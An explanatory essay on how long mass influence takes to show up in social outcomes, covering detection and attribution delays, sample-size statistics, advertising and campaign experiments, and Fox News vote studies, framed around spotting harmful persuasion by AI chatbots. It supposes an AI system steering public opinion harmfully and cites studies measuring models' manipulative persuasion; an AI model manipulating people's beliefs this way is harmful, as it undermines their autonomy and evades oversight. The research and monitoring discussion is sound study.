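# How long large-scale influence takes to show up in measurable social outcomes

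## The steps between a message and a measurable social change

Large-scale influence occurs when one source, such as a broadcaster, an advertiser, a government, a social-media platform or an AI chatbot, shapes what many people believe or do. Economists, political scientists and epidemiologists look for its effects in measurable social outcomes such as vote shares, sales, illness rates and survey answers. Effects can appear within days or take years, and some never become large enough to distinguish from normal variation in the data. Even when a change is obvious, finding its cause takes more time.

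These delays matter more now that AI systems hold persuasive conversations with very large numbers of people. If such a system were pushing opinion in a harmful direction, people could notice by watching polls or health records. Whether they noticed in time would depend on a series of steps, which are easiest to follow in an invented case.

### From exposure to a social total

In a hypothetical country of one million adults, half get a flu vaccine every autumn. In March a message begins to circulate, almost entirely in the north, claiming that the vaccine does not benefit healthy adults. By summer it has reached 400,000 people. This contact between a person and a message is called exposure, and many attempts at influence fail at this step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that voters must receive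 a political message before they can accept it. To see how hard it is to reach people, they ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered users a dollar to talk to a persuasive chatbot. It appeared to 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a yield of under 1%. A chatbot that people already consult every day would not have this problem, so the figure is more relevant to campaigns that must recruit an audience.

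About half of the 400,000 people in the invented case would have skipped the vaccine anyway, so the message cannot lower the vaccination rate through them, even if they agree with it. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call this "preaching to the converted". A small average effect could therefore mean that few people were open to persuasion, or that many were but the message was weak. Suppose the message changes the minds of 15% of the other 200,000, or 30,000 people.

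The vaccine only becomes available in October, and by then some of the 30,000 have returned to their old view. This shrinking of an effect after exposure ends is called decay, and its speed varies a good deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with a chatbot remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper fall, from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 at a follow-up in September 2026. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable decay, but only over 14 days and for a general habit of mind, not an opinion on a policy. If 40% of the 30,000 still doubt the vaccine in October, that leaves 12,000 people.

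Belief then has to affect behaviour. Some of the doubters still get vaccinated, because a nurse visits their office or a spouse has booked appointments for them both. If half of them do, 6,000 people skip the vaccine because of the message. The message reached 40% of all adults, but it lowers the national vaccination rate by only 0.6 percentage points, from 50% to 49.4%.

Survey experiments avoid several of these losses because participants have agreed to pay attention and answer questions minutes later. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an experimental effect would survive in the real world, using the example of a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which suggests that nobody knows the true figure.

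A message's effect can also grow along these steps. People repeat what they have heard to friends who never encountered the message, and repeated exposure may have an effect where a single contact did not. Opposite effects can also cancel out in a social total. If the message put 6,000 people off the vaccine and alarmed 6,000 others into having it, the vaccination rate would not change.

### Onset, detection and attribution

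The onset delay is the time from first exposure to a real change in the outcome. The detection delay is the time from that change until it appears in the data, and the attribution delay is the time from then until there is credible evidence of the cause.

In the invented country, the vaccination rate cannot change between March and October, so the onset delay is seven months. The first season's figures come out the following April. They show a fall of 0.6 points, which nobody remarks on because the rate commonly moves by a point from one year to the next. By the second autumn, people in the north have encountered the message many times, some of them in the week of their appointment, and the national rate drops to 47%. The figures showing this drop come out in April of the third year. Researchers then need another 14 months to collect regional records and rule out other explanations.

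| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | The message begins to circulate | |
| October, year 1 | Fewer people have the vaccine | 7 months (onset delay) |
| April, year 3 | Published figures show a clear fall | 18 months (detection delay) |
| June, year 4 | A study ties part of the fall to the message | 14 months (attribution delay) |

The delays add up to 39 months, because each begins where the one before it ends. Three vaccination seasons have passed in the meantime.

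Epidemiologists similarly divide the history of a cancer into an induction period, from exposure to when cells turn malignant, and a latency period, from then to diagnosis. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* points out that they can seldom tell the two apart in practice, so they commonly report the sum. Studies of influence have the same difficulty, because the date when opinion began to change is usually reconstructed later.

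Climate science distinguishes detecting a change from attributing it to a cause. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, defines detection as demonstrating that the climate has changed in a statistical sense, without giving a reason, and attribution as establishing the most likely causes with a stated level of confidence. Later IPCC guidance specifies that attribution requires a detected change, either in the variable itself or in one closely associated with it. A planned experiment can combine the two steps because its design fixes the cause in advance. Climate scientists cannot run such an experiment on the whole planet, and people who study a whole society often face much the same limit.

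### Telling a change from chance

Detecting a change means comparing it with the variation that would exist anyway. Researchers usually measure that variation with the standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of individual values from their average. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* gives the example of six values, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which have an average of 3.3 and an SD of 1.2. If these were six people's trust in a vaccine on a five-point scale, a message that lowered everyone's score by 0.12 would have an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers often report effects in SDs so that they can compare outcomes measured on different scales.

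The standard error (SE) measures how far an estimate from a sample is likely to be from the true value by chance. For an average, it is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people. In this example, it is about 0.5 with six people and would be 0.05 with 600 people and the same spread. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, so studies of smaller effects need much larger samples.

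In an opinion poll of 1,000 people, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a fall of 0.6 points would be too small to detect reliably.

A complete register of vaccinations has no sampling error, but a message's effect can still be hard to detect in it because the true rate varies with the weather, the news and the supply of vaccine. According to the IPCC, a real response may escape detection because it is weak relative to natural variability or because the chosen measure is insensitive to it. For example, average global rainfall can stay much the same while some latitudes grow wetter and others drier. Similarly, a message that polarises a population could leave its average opinion unchanged. It is also possible to mistake chance variation for an effect. People tend to ask about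 causes only after something striking has happened, such as a severe drought or an astonishing election, and because they picked the event for being extreme, they cannot easily use the same data to judge how unlikely it was.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Even if the fall to 47% is certain, it may have nothing to do with the message. A factory problem might have made the vaccine scarce that autumn, or the people who encountered the message might already have been less inclined to get vaccinated. Both are cases of confounding, the distortion that arises when something else affects both exposure and outcome, or changes at the same time as exposure.

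A randomised experiment is the cleanest remedy. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, to watch a person make the case on video, or to watch an unrelated video. Support for the policy was about 13 points higher in the first two groups than in the third. Because chance decided who saw what, no other systematic difference between the groups could explain the gap. Companies and campaigns can do the same in the field by deliberately leaving some people unexposed as a holdout group. But someone has to set this up before the exposure begins, and nobody did so for most large-scale influence.

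Without random assignment, two simple comparisons suggest themselves. One could compare the north before and after the message, or compare the north with the south afterwards. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, spell out what each takes for granted. The first assumes that nothing else would have changed the outcome, the second that exposure was as good as random. Difference-in-differences gets by with a weaker assumption. It takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the unexposed group:

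| Vaccination rate | Before the message | Second autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (exposed) | 52% | 47% | −5 points |
| South (not yet exposed) | 48% | 47% | −1 point |
| North minus south | 4 points | 0 points | −4 points |

Anyone who compared the north before and after the message would attribute the whole five-point fall to it. Anyone who compared the two regions in the second autumn would find no difference and conclude that the message had done nothing. Difference-in-differences puts the message's effect at a fall of four points. Half of the country's adults live in the north, so the message accounts for two points of the three-point fall in the national rate, and the shortage accounts for the third.

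The answer depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the message the two regions would have changed by the same amount. If the shortage was worse in the north and would have lowered its figure by three points on its own, the effect of the message there is two points, not four. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because they can't observe the north without the message. Instead they look at whether the two regions moved together in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove that they would have done so in the year in question. Baker and colleagues also require that the outcome not respond before exposure officially begins, and that exposure in one place not affect outcomes elsewhere. Messages easily break this last condition. If northerners pass the message on to relatives in the south, the southern figure falls too and the estimate is too small.

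In the same figures, 53% of northerners went without the vaccine in the second autumn, and 49% would have done so without the message. Of every 53 people who skipped the vaccine, four therefore did so because of the message, assuming it led nobody to get vaccinated. Jun and Lee call this share the backward persuasion rate. It can't be used to identify which individuals were persuaded.

Media usually spread from place to place, and this staggered rollout lets researchers compare the places reached early with those reached late. Jun and Lee mention studies that used the arrival of cable television in rural Indian villages and the expansion of the Rede Globo network across Brazil. In Brazil, the network's dramas showed small families, and the outcome measured was whether women gave birth. The method works only while some places have not yet been reached, so it can't be used within a country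 where a chatbot is released everywhere on the same day.

Staggered rollouts can also mislead the regression that economists used for many years. It in effect treats early places as a comparison for later ones, even though the early places may still be changing because of their own exposure. In principle, it can produce a negative estimate when every true effect is positive. To learn how often this matters, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign flipped in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the newer method, but much of that was noise. The sign flipped and the two estimates also differed by more than chance would explain in only 2.8% or 3.9% of comparisons. Older studies of media effects therefore deserve some caution on this point, but not dismissal. The newer methods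 do not fix a study whose regions were not on parallel paths.

### What there is to watch in an AI system

Everything so far concerns the end of the chain, where influence shows up in measurable social outcomes such as votes, survey answers, sales or illness rates. Looking for influence there is called outcome-based detection, or downstream monitoring. With an AI system, it is possible to look at earlier steps in the chain.

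Researchers can test an AI system's ability to persuade before anybody uses it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments and found that they shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had found chatbots and advertisements about equally persuasive. Once a system is in use, researchers can also observe what it says, how often it presses a view, and how many people it talks to. These tests and observations are process-level checks because they examine the influence itself without waiting for its results.

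*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates the harm in a manipulative process from the harm in its outcome, and measures both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. "Outcome" here means a change in one participant's beliefs or choices after a conversation. That is several steps before a change in any society-wide measure, so experiments of this kind still belong with the process-level checks. The results are also a reason not to rely on any single check, because how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

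The case for watching society as well goes back at least to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023). They proposed evaluating AI at three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) and argued that some harms are too small to notice in individual conversations and become visible only across a whole population. They conceded that social systems are noisy and that an AI system's direct effects may remain unknown until after its release.

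Older media provide much of the evidence on how far a society can rely on outcome-based detection to reveal harmful influence by AI, and to reveal it early enough to act. They are useful because in many cases exposure began long enough ago for all three delays to have passed.

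## Advertising: large experiments, noisy sales and fading effects

Many companies can't tell whether an advertising campaign changed their sales at all, even though advertising should be one of the easiest kinds of mass influence to measure. An online advertiser can record who saw an advertisement, leave a random group unexposed, and count what both groups buy over the following weeks. The main difficulty is that people's purchases vary far more than any advertisement could change them.

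### How many people an experiment needs

In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments in which large US retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on online advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. Lewis and Rao estimated each campaign's return on investment, which is the profit from extra sales minus the cost of the advertising, as a percentage of that cost. The confidence interval, the range of returns compatible with the data, had a median width of over 100 percentage points. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% could therefore have lost 30% of its spending or made a 70% return.

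An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), gives a typical example, with figures close to the medians of the retail experiments. Over two weeks, customers spend an average of $7 each at a store. The standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents per customer, and the store keeps half of any extra sales as profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per customer, or 5%. A 25% return would be excellent for the store, but 35 cents is less than half a percent of the standard deviation.

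A standard formula gives the number of people needed to detect an effect with two groups of equal size:

n per group ≈ 15.7 × (SD / effect)²

The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. On a normal curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7. The factor of 2 is included because both groups contribute chance error.

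If the standard deviation of sales is ten times the mean and the advertisement raises sales by 5%, the standard deviation is 200 times the effect. The square of 200 is 40,000, so each group needs about 630,000 people. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 2.5 million.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. It is about four times the SD divided by the square root of n. The store could usually detect a rise in sales of about 12.5% with 100,000 people in each group, and a 4% rise with a million.

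Finding out whether the advertising was worth the money is harder still. The store in the example breaks even if sales rise by 4% and earns a 25% return if they rise by 5%. An experiment needs nearly 16 million people per group to distinguish between these two outcomes. Only three of the 25 real experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao calculate that the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

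*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes an experiment with a North American retailer. In autumn 2007, Lewis and Reiley matched almost 1.6 million of the retailer's customers to Yahoo accounts and let a random 81% of them see its advertisements there. This group bought nearly 5% more than the holdout group during the campaign. If that estimate was right, the retailer earned back nearly twice what it spent, but chance alone could have produced a difference that large. If the campaign had only broken even, the experiment would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect.

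A follow-up experiment used equal groups and two years of earlier purchases for each customer. The researchers also showed the holdout group unrelated advertisements to identify who would have seen the campaign, and left everyone else out of the comparison. The estimate was again about 5%, this time statistically significant. Past purchases helped because they explained some of the variation between customers. In general, if earlier data explains half of the variance in an outcome, an experiment needs half as many people.

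### Advertisements aimed at likely buyers

Many advertisers compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, without running an experiment. This comparison is misleading because advertisers target likely buyers. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings in $30 of profit, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people it reaches were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than the people it doesn't, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect needed to break even. Even a difference of one point would be 60 times as large.

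Search advertising is an extreme case, because the advertisement appears when somebody is already looking for the product. A person who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine will probably buy shoes on eBay with or without an advertisement. If that person clicks on eBay's advertisement first, the sale is usually attributed to the advertisement. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested this by experimentally switching off eBay's search advertisements. Lewis and colleagues report that the eBay study estimated the company had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year.

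Even a sudden change that coincides with an advertisement can be misleading. When one national brand advertised on Yahoo's home page for a single day, people who saw the advertisement searched for the brand about twice as often that day as on the days around it. But searches for the brand rose almost as much in a randomly chosen control group that saw an irrelevant advertisement. People who spend more time online on a given day are more likely to see any advertisement, and they also search more for everything. The advertisement itself increased searches by 5.1%. Lewis and colleagues call this kind of confounding "activity bias".

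Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether better data would solve the problem in *Close Enough?*, using 663 randomised experiments at Facebook with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Without using the control groups, they tried to reproduce the experimental results by comparing exposed users with unexposed ones, drawing on over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They used two methods. Matching compared users who had a similar estimated probability of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning predicted both exposure and purchases from the data and looked for a link between the prediction errors.

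| Median increase due to the advertising | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps such as buying, the better of the two methods gave a median increase almost five times the experimental figure. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the methods. Facebook holds an automated auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and it doesn't keep all the information that determined who won. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, also found that non-experimental methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results.

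An advertiser also can't correct such estimates by dividing them by five, because the error can go in either direction. When Lewis and Reiley ignored their holdout group and compared customers who had seen the retailer's advertisements with those who hadn't, the advertising seemed to reduce sales by three times as much as it had actually raised them. Heavy users of Yahoo bought less from the retailer whether or not they saw the advertisements. That gap was steady over time, so difference-in-differences could remove it. The resulting estimate was slightly higher than the experimental one and precise enough to be statistically significant. The researchers could trust it partly because they had the experiment to compare it with.

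### Television advertising for 288 brands

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 established brands of consumer goods. They combined weekly sales from 12,671 US stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of how many people saw each brand's advertisements in each local television market. Companies buy as much as 80% of this airtime well in advance, and stations sell some of the rest in bundles, so the exact week and place in which an advertisement runs is partly accidental. They used this accidental variation to estimate the effect of advertising, after adjusting for differences between stores, for the seasons and for national trends.

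The results are elasticities, the percentage change in sales from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014, so doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. For two thirds of the brands, five years of data were not enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Without the adjustments, the median would have been about twice as high.

Earlier surveys of published studies reported averages above 0.15, over six times the 0.023 that Shapiro and colleagues found. Different methods may explain some of the gap, as may publication bias, since striking results are more likely to reach a journal. Experiments from the 1980s that randomised television advertisements across households found an average of 0.05 for established products.

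The new estimates come from observational data, so they depend on the assumption that companies don't time their advertising to match brief changes in local demand. Shapiro and colleagues checked this by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between television markets, and got nearly the same results. They studied established brands, so the figures may not apply to new products, because viewers have more to learn about those.

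For over 80% of the brands, an average week's advertising cost more than it earned. The companies kept spending, although they could have bought the same data that the researchers used. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may have feared that finding the advertising unprofitable would hurt their careers, or may have overestimated its effect from the start. If so, learning about an effect takes longer partly because the people with access to the data have little reason to look.

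### How long an advertisement keeps working

An advertisement can affect purchases long after somebody sees it. The standard way to represent this carryover is to treat past advertising as a stock that shrinks over time:

stock today = ad today + λ × stock yesterday

Here λ (lambda) is the share that remains from one period to the next. If a company runs 100 units of advertising in one week and λ is 0.9 per week, 90 units remain a week later and 81 the week after. The half-life, the time until half is gone, is ln(0.5) / ln(λ), which is about 6.6 weeks in this example. If λ were 0.5, the half-life would be one week.

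The model also applies to continuous advertising. With 100 units of advertising every week and a λ of 0.9, the stock rises towards 1,000, reaching half that level after 6.6 weeks and 90% of it after about 22 weeks. Sales would begin to respond in the first week, but the response would take about five months to approach its full size.

Shapiro and colleagues assumed a weekly carryover rate (λ) of 0.9, in line with earlier research. When they estimated λ separately for each brand, the typical elasticity was still small. Carryover is hard to measure because it smooths out the variation in advertising that researchers need. For the median brand, the unexplained variation in weekly advertising was 41% of its average level, but for the advertising stock, which includes carryover from past weeks, it was only 3% of the average.

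Monthly or yearly data can make carryover look longer than it is. Suppose the true λ is 0.5 per month, a half-life of one month, and a company advertises evenly all year. The effect of January's advertising has almost disappeared by the summer, but half of the effect of December's comes in the following year. Across all twelve months, about 8% of the effect of the year's advertising comes in the following year and 92% in the same year. An analyst with only yearly totals would infer that λ is about 0.09 per year. The half-life formula then gives 3.5 months instead of one.

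Habits and trends add to the error because they make one year's sales resemble the last for reasons unrelated to advertising. In 1976, Darral Clarke drew attention to this problem by comparing published studies that used data collected at different intervals. Clarke concluded that 90% of advertising's effect on sales of established, inexpensive, frequently bought products came within three to nine months, while estimates from yearly data had implied that the effect lasted for years.

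Daily records avoid this bias, but advertisers still have to decide how long to keep counting sales after a campaign. Most stop after one to four weeks. Lewis and colleagues explain that each additional week adds less of the effect, while random variation keeps accumulating. The table shows this for one week of advertising with a λ of 0.9, assuming people's purchases vary independently from week to week.

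| Weeks of sales counted | Share of the total effect included | People needed, compared with counting 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.3 times as many |
| 4 | 34% | 1.5 times as many |
| 12 | 72% | the same |
| 26 | 94% | 1.3 times as many |
| 52 | over 99% | 2.3 times as many |

In this case 12 weeks is about the best measurement period, but with a λ of 0.5 it would be two weeks. The advertiser would need to know how fast the effect fades to choose the best period. Measuring the whole effect requires waiting a year and recruiting more than twice as many people.

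Effects can also grow when exposure continues. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of long experiments in industry, describes tests in which online services changed how many advertisements their users got. At the music service Pandora, Goli and colleagues found that the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. At Google, the effects were still growing after many weeks. These experiments measured how people respond to the quantity of advertising, not whether it persuaded them to buy anything. Even so, stopping the Pandora test at two months could have missed more than half of the one-year effect.

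### Campaign advertising fades within weeks

Advertising does little to help a campaign if its effect fades before polling day. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, measured this fading during the 2006 race for governor of Texas. The campaign of Rick Perry, the incumbent, let them randomise about $2 million of television and radio advertising in the opening months. They randomised when the television advertisements began in each media market and how many ran there, and used a telephone poll to track voters' preferences.

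Because the start dates varied at random, the researchers could compare markets where the advertisements were already on the air with markets where they had not yet started. The advertisements quickly moved voters towards Perry, but the effect had largely gone by the week after they aired. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes the effects as "strong but short-lived" in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*.

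Polls have to be frequent to catch an effect like this. If advertisements raised a candidate's support by five points and the effect had a half-life of a week, only 0.3 points would remain after four weeks. A monthly poll could easily miss the rise. The effects of some AI conversations fade much more slowly, with over a third remaining after a month.

A campaign can avoid the fading by advertising right up to the election, but by then its opponents are usually doing the same and many voters have made up their minds. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kalla and Broockman pooled the results of many field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. According to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), it found that the average effect of partisan campaigns on vote choice was indistinguishable from zero. The same paper reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which social-media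 creators changed people's policy attitudes and views of the parties. The changes were modest, but larger than those usually found for political advertising.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on online campaign advertising, which covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. For six weeks, randomly chosen participants saw no political advertisements, while Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 132. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

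One reason may be that many of the advertisements weren't meant to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential advertisements the Facebook control group saw, 46% were requests for donations and 26% were meant to persuade. Both parties mostly addressed their own supporters. Allcott and colleagues also caution that they tested only the last six weeks of a polarised, heavily covered contest, and that advertising could have larger effects earlier in a campaign or in other countries.

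The researchers set the cause in advance in both experiments, so there should have been almost no attribution delay. Yet the Texas results appeared in a journal five years after the advertisements ran, and the Facebook and Instagram results appeared more than five years after the election. The researchers may have known the results much earlier, but in both cases anyone who relied on published evidence had to wait until after the next election for the same office.

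### Small effects can still pay or decide a close race

An experiment can find no detectable effect even when there is one. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, so the average score is the margin between the two candidates. For removing all political advertisements, their confidence intervals exclude changes of more than 0.027 on this scale, or 2.7 points of margin. Several US states have had closer presidential results than that.

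Advertising is also cheap enough for a small effect to be worth buying. A research brief on the study, published by the Cato Institute, a US think tank, puts the gain from another $1,000 of spending at no more than 30 net votes and $2,208 in donations, and the true gain could be zero. For television, the brief cites an earlier estimate of 6 votes per $1,000. At that rate, the 537 votes that decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000 would have cost about $90,000, provided the other side did not respond with more advertising.

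Spenkuch and Toniatti studied presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012. According to *How social media creators shape mass politics*, they estimated that seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican advertisements raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points. Most of this effect came from encouraging supporters to vote and discouraging opponents from voting, which may be why experiments that measure only vote choice find such small effects.

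When support is near 50%, the standard deviation of a single vote is 50 percentage points, about 167 times an effect of 0.3 points. By the sample-size formula, an experiment without earlier data on its participants would need about 436,000 people in each group to detect that effect, several times as many as took part in the whole Facebook and Instagram study.

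## Television in the United States and Italy: voting effects over years and decades

A television channel can reach the same people every day for years, so its influence has much longer to build up than a six-week campaign's. Its influence is also harder to measure, because broadcasters don't withhold their signal from a random set of towns. In the United States and Italy, however, new channels reached different places at different times, for reasons that had little to do with politics. Economists have used these differences in timing to estimate how television changed votes.

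### Fox News arrives in some towns first

Fox News, a 24-hour news channel to the political right of its competitors, launched on US cable television in October 1996, a month before that year's presidential election. Most towns had only one cable company, and each company had room for a limited number of channels, so Fox had to persuade companies one at a time to carry it, often in place of another channel. TCI, a large cable company, signed early. By November 2000 its successor offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. Neighbouring towns could therefore get the channel in different years.

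In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used this uneven spread to estimate the channel's effect on the 2000 election. They matched a directory of cable systems to voting records for 9,256 towns in 28 states and applied difference-in-differences to the Republican vote in 1996 and 2000.

At first sight, Fox News seemed to hurt the Republicans. Their share of the two-party vote rose by 5.9 percentage points in towns with the channel and by 7.1 points in towns without it. But the towns with Fox were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried 45 channels on average instead of 25. DellaVigna and Kaplan gave more weight to towns with more voters and adjusted for such differences step by step:

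| Adjustments | Estimated effect on the Republican share |
|---|---|
| None | −0.25 points (not significant) |
| Population characteristics | +0.27 points (not significant) |
| Population and cable system | +0.80 points |
| The same, within congressional districts | +0.42 points |
| The same, within counties | +0.69 points |

They preferred the last two estimates, which compare towns close to each other, and concluded that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 points where it was available. About a third of the population lived in those towns, so the national effect was around 0.2 points, or 200,000 votes. This was too small to notice in the national result, since the Republican share in these towns rose by about 3.5 points between the two elections. But it could have decided the presidency, because the same calculation gives over 10,000 votes in Florida, about 20 times George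 W. Bush's winning margin there.

The estimate changes so much with the adjustments that how far it can be trusted depends largely on why some towns got the channel first. Among towns with similar populations, the more Republican ones were more likely to have it. That link disappeared once DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns in the same district with similar cable systems. They also found no sign that the towns with Fox News had already been moving to the right between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, though they had these earlier election results for less than half of the towns. Towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003 showed no unusual change in the 2000 election, as one would expect if the channel itself was responsible for the effect.

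An earlier draft of the same study found no effect. It counted every town equally and included 546 towns where Fox News was available only in some parts or the voting data looked unreliable. It also lacked data from four states, which made little difference. DellaVigna and Kaplan explain these changes in the published article, and their reasons are sensible. Still, the result depends on these choices, so it is less certain than its standard error suggests.

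### The persuasion rate

An effect of 0.4 points on a town's vote could mean that the channel persuaded a large share of a small audience or a small share of a large one. The persuasion rate distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who encounter it and would not otherwise have done what it promotes. The invented vaccine message had a rate of 15%, though that was for beliefs rather than behaviour.

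For Fox News, DellaVigna and Kaplan's formula reduces to:

persuasion rate = (effect on vote share / effect on audience) × (turnout² / Democratic voters as a share of all adults)

The second part corrects for the fact that the audience figure covers all adults, while the vote share covers only voters. Turnout was 56% and Democratic voters made up 30.6% of adults, so this part is 0.56² / 0.306, or about 1.02. In the comparison within congressional districts, Fox News on cable raised the vote share by 0.42 points and the share of adults who watched it in a given week by about 12.7 points. The persuasion rate is therefore 1.02 × 0.42 / 12.7, or 3.4%. The comparison within counties gives about 8%.

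In a town of 1,000 adults, 254 vote Republican, 306 vote Democratic and 440 don't vote. When the local cable company adds Fox News, 127 more people watch it, and about 95 of them were not already voting Republican. At a persuasion rate of 3.4%, the channel persuades three of those 95 to vote Republican, one or two of whom would otherwise not have voted. The Republican share of the vote rises from 45.3% to 45.7%.

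The estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. These figures count anyone who remembered watching in the past week. DellaVigna and Kaplan also made estimates from viewing diaries, counting only people who had watched for at least half an hour without a break. That audience is less than a third as large, so the same votes imply a persuasion rate of 12% or 28%. The range from 3% to 28% is too wide to settle how persuasive the channel was, but it isn't implausible. By the same kind of calculation, canvassers and telephone calls in field experiments persuaded between 4% and 26% of non-voters to vote.

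### Did the effect grow?

Towns that had Fox News in 2000 moved another 0.2 points towards the Republicans by 2004, although that could be chance. DellaVigna and Kaplan had expected the effect to shrink if viewers learned to allow for the channel's slant. Campaign advertisements in the Texas experiment had lost most of their effect within a week, but they had stopped airing, while Fox News continued to broadcast.

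By 2002 the great majority of cable subscribers could watch Fox News, so few towns without it were left for comparison. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the channel's number instead. People who flick through channels usually start near the beginning of the list, so they are more likely to stop at channel 25 than at channel 65. Cable companies often numbered new channels in the order they added them and rarely changed the numbers afterwards. The channel's number is therefore what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much people watch but should have no other connection with how they vote.

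A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) led people to watch Fox News for about 2.5 more minutes a week. This extra viewing raised the Republican vote share in the 2008 election by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the channel's position.

Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign that cable companies gave Fox News better channel positions in conservative areas. The position did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, before Fox News could have had much influence. It also did not predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched Fox News. Those subscribers had a different channel list, but if local taste had determined the cable position, they should also have watched more where that position was better.

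Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places listed in DellaVigna and Kaplan's data as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it, according to records from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. Using the better records, they estimated the effect at 0.26 to 0.36 points. The corrected data therefore support an effect in 2000, but not one as large as originally estimated.

Martin and Yurukoglu estimated the channel's total influence with a model of how people choose what to watch and how their views then change. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. They attribute the growth to a larger audience and an increasingly conservative slant. The later figures are much less certain than the 0.3 points, because they extrapolate from the effect of a few extra minutes of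 viewing to the removal of the whole channel.

In *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021) applied the channel-position method to every presidential election from 2000 to 2020. They found little effect in 2000 and 2004. A typical difference in position gave the Republicans 0.37 points in 2008, about 0.5 in 2012, and about 0.6 in both 2016 and 2020. This suggests that the effect grew for roughly 12 years and levelled off about 20 years after the channel's launch. The pace of growth is uncertain because the 2008 estimate is not statistically significant on its own.

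In other elections the effect appeared even later. It became statistically significant for the Senate in 2016, for governors in the second half of the 2010s, and for the House of Representatives in 2018. DellaVigna and Kaplan, however, found an effect of 0.7 points on Senate elections in 2000. Ash and colleagues mention a study by Clinton and Enamorado that found no effect of the channel's early spread on House elections, which fits their finding that the House effect became significant only in 2018.

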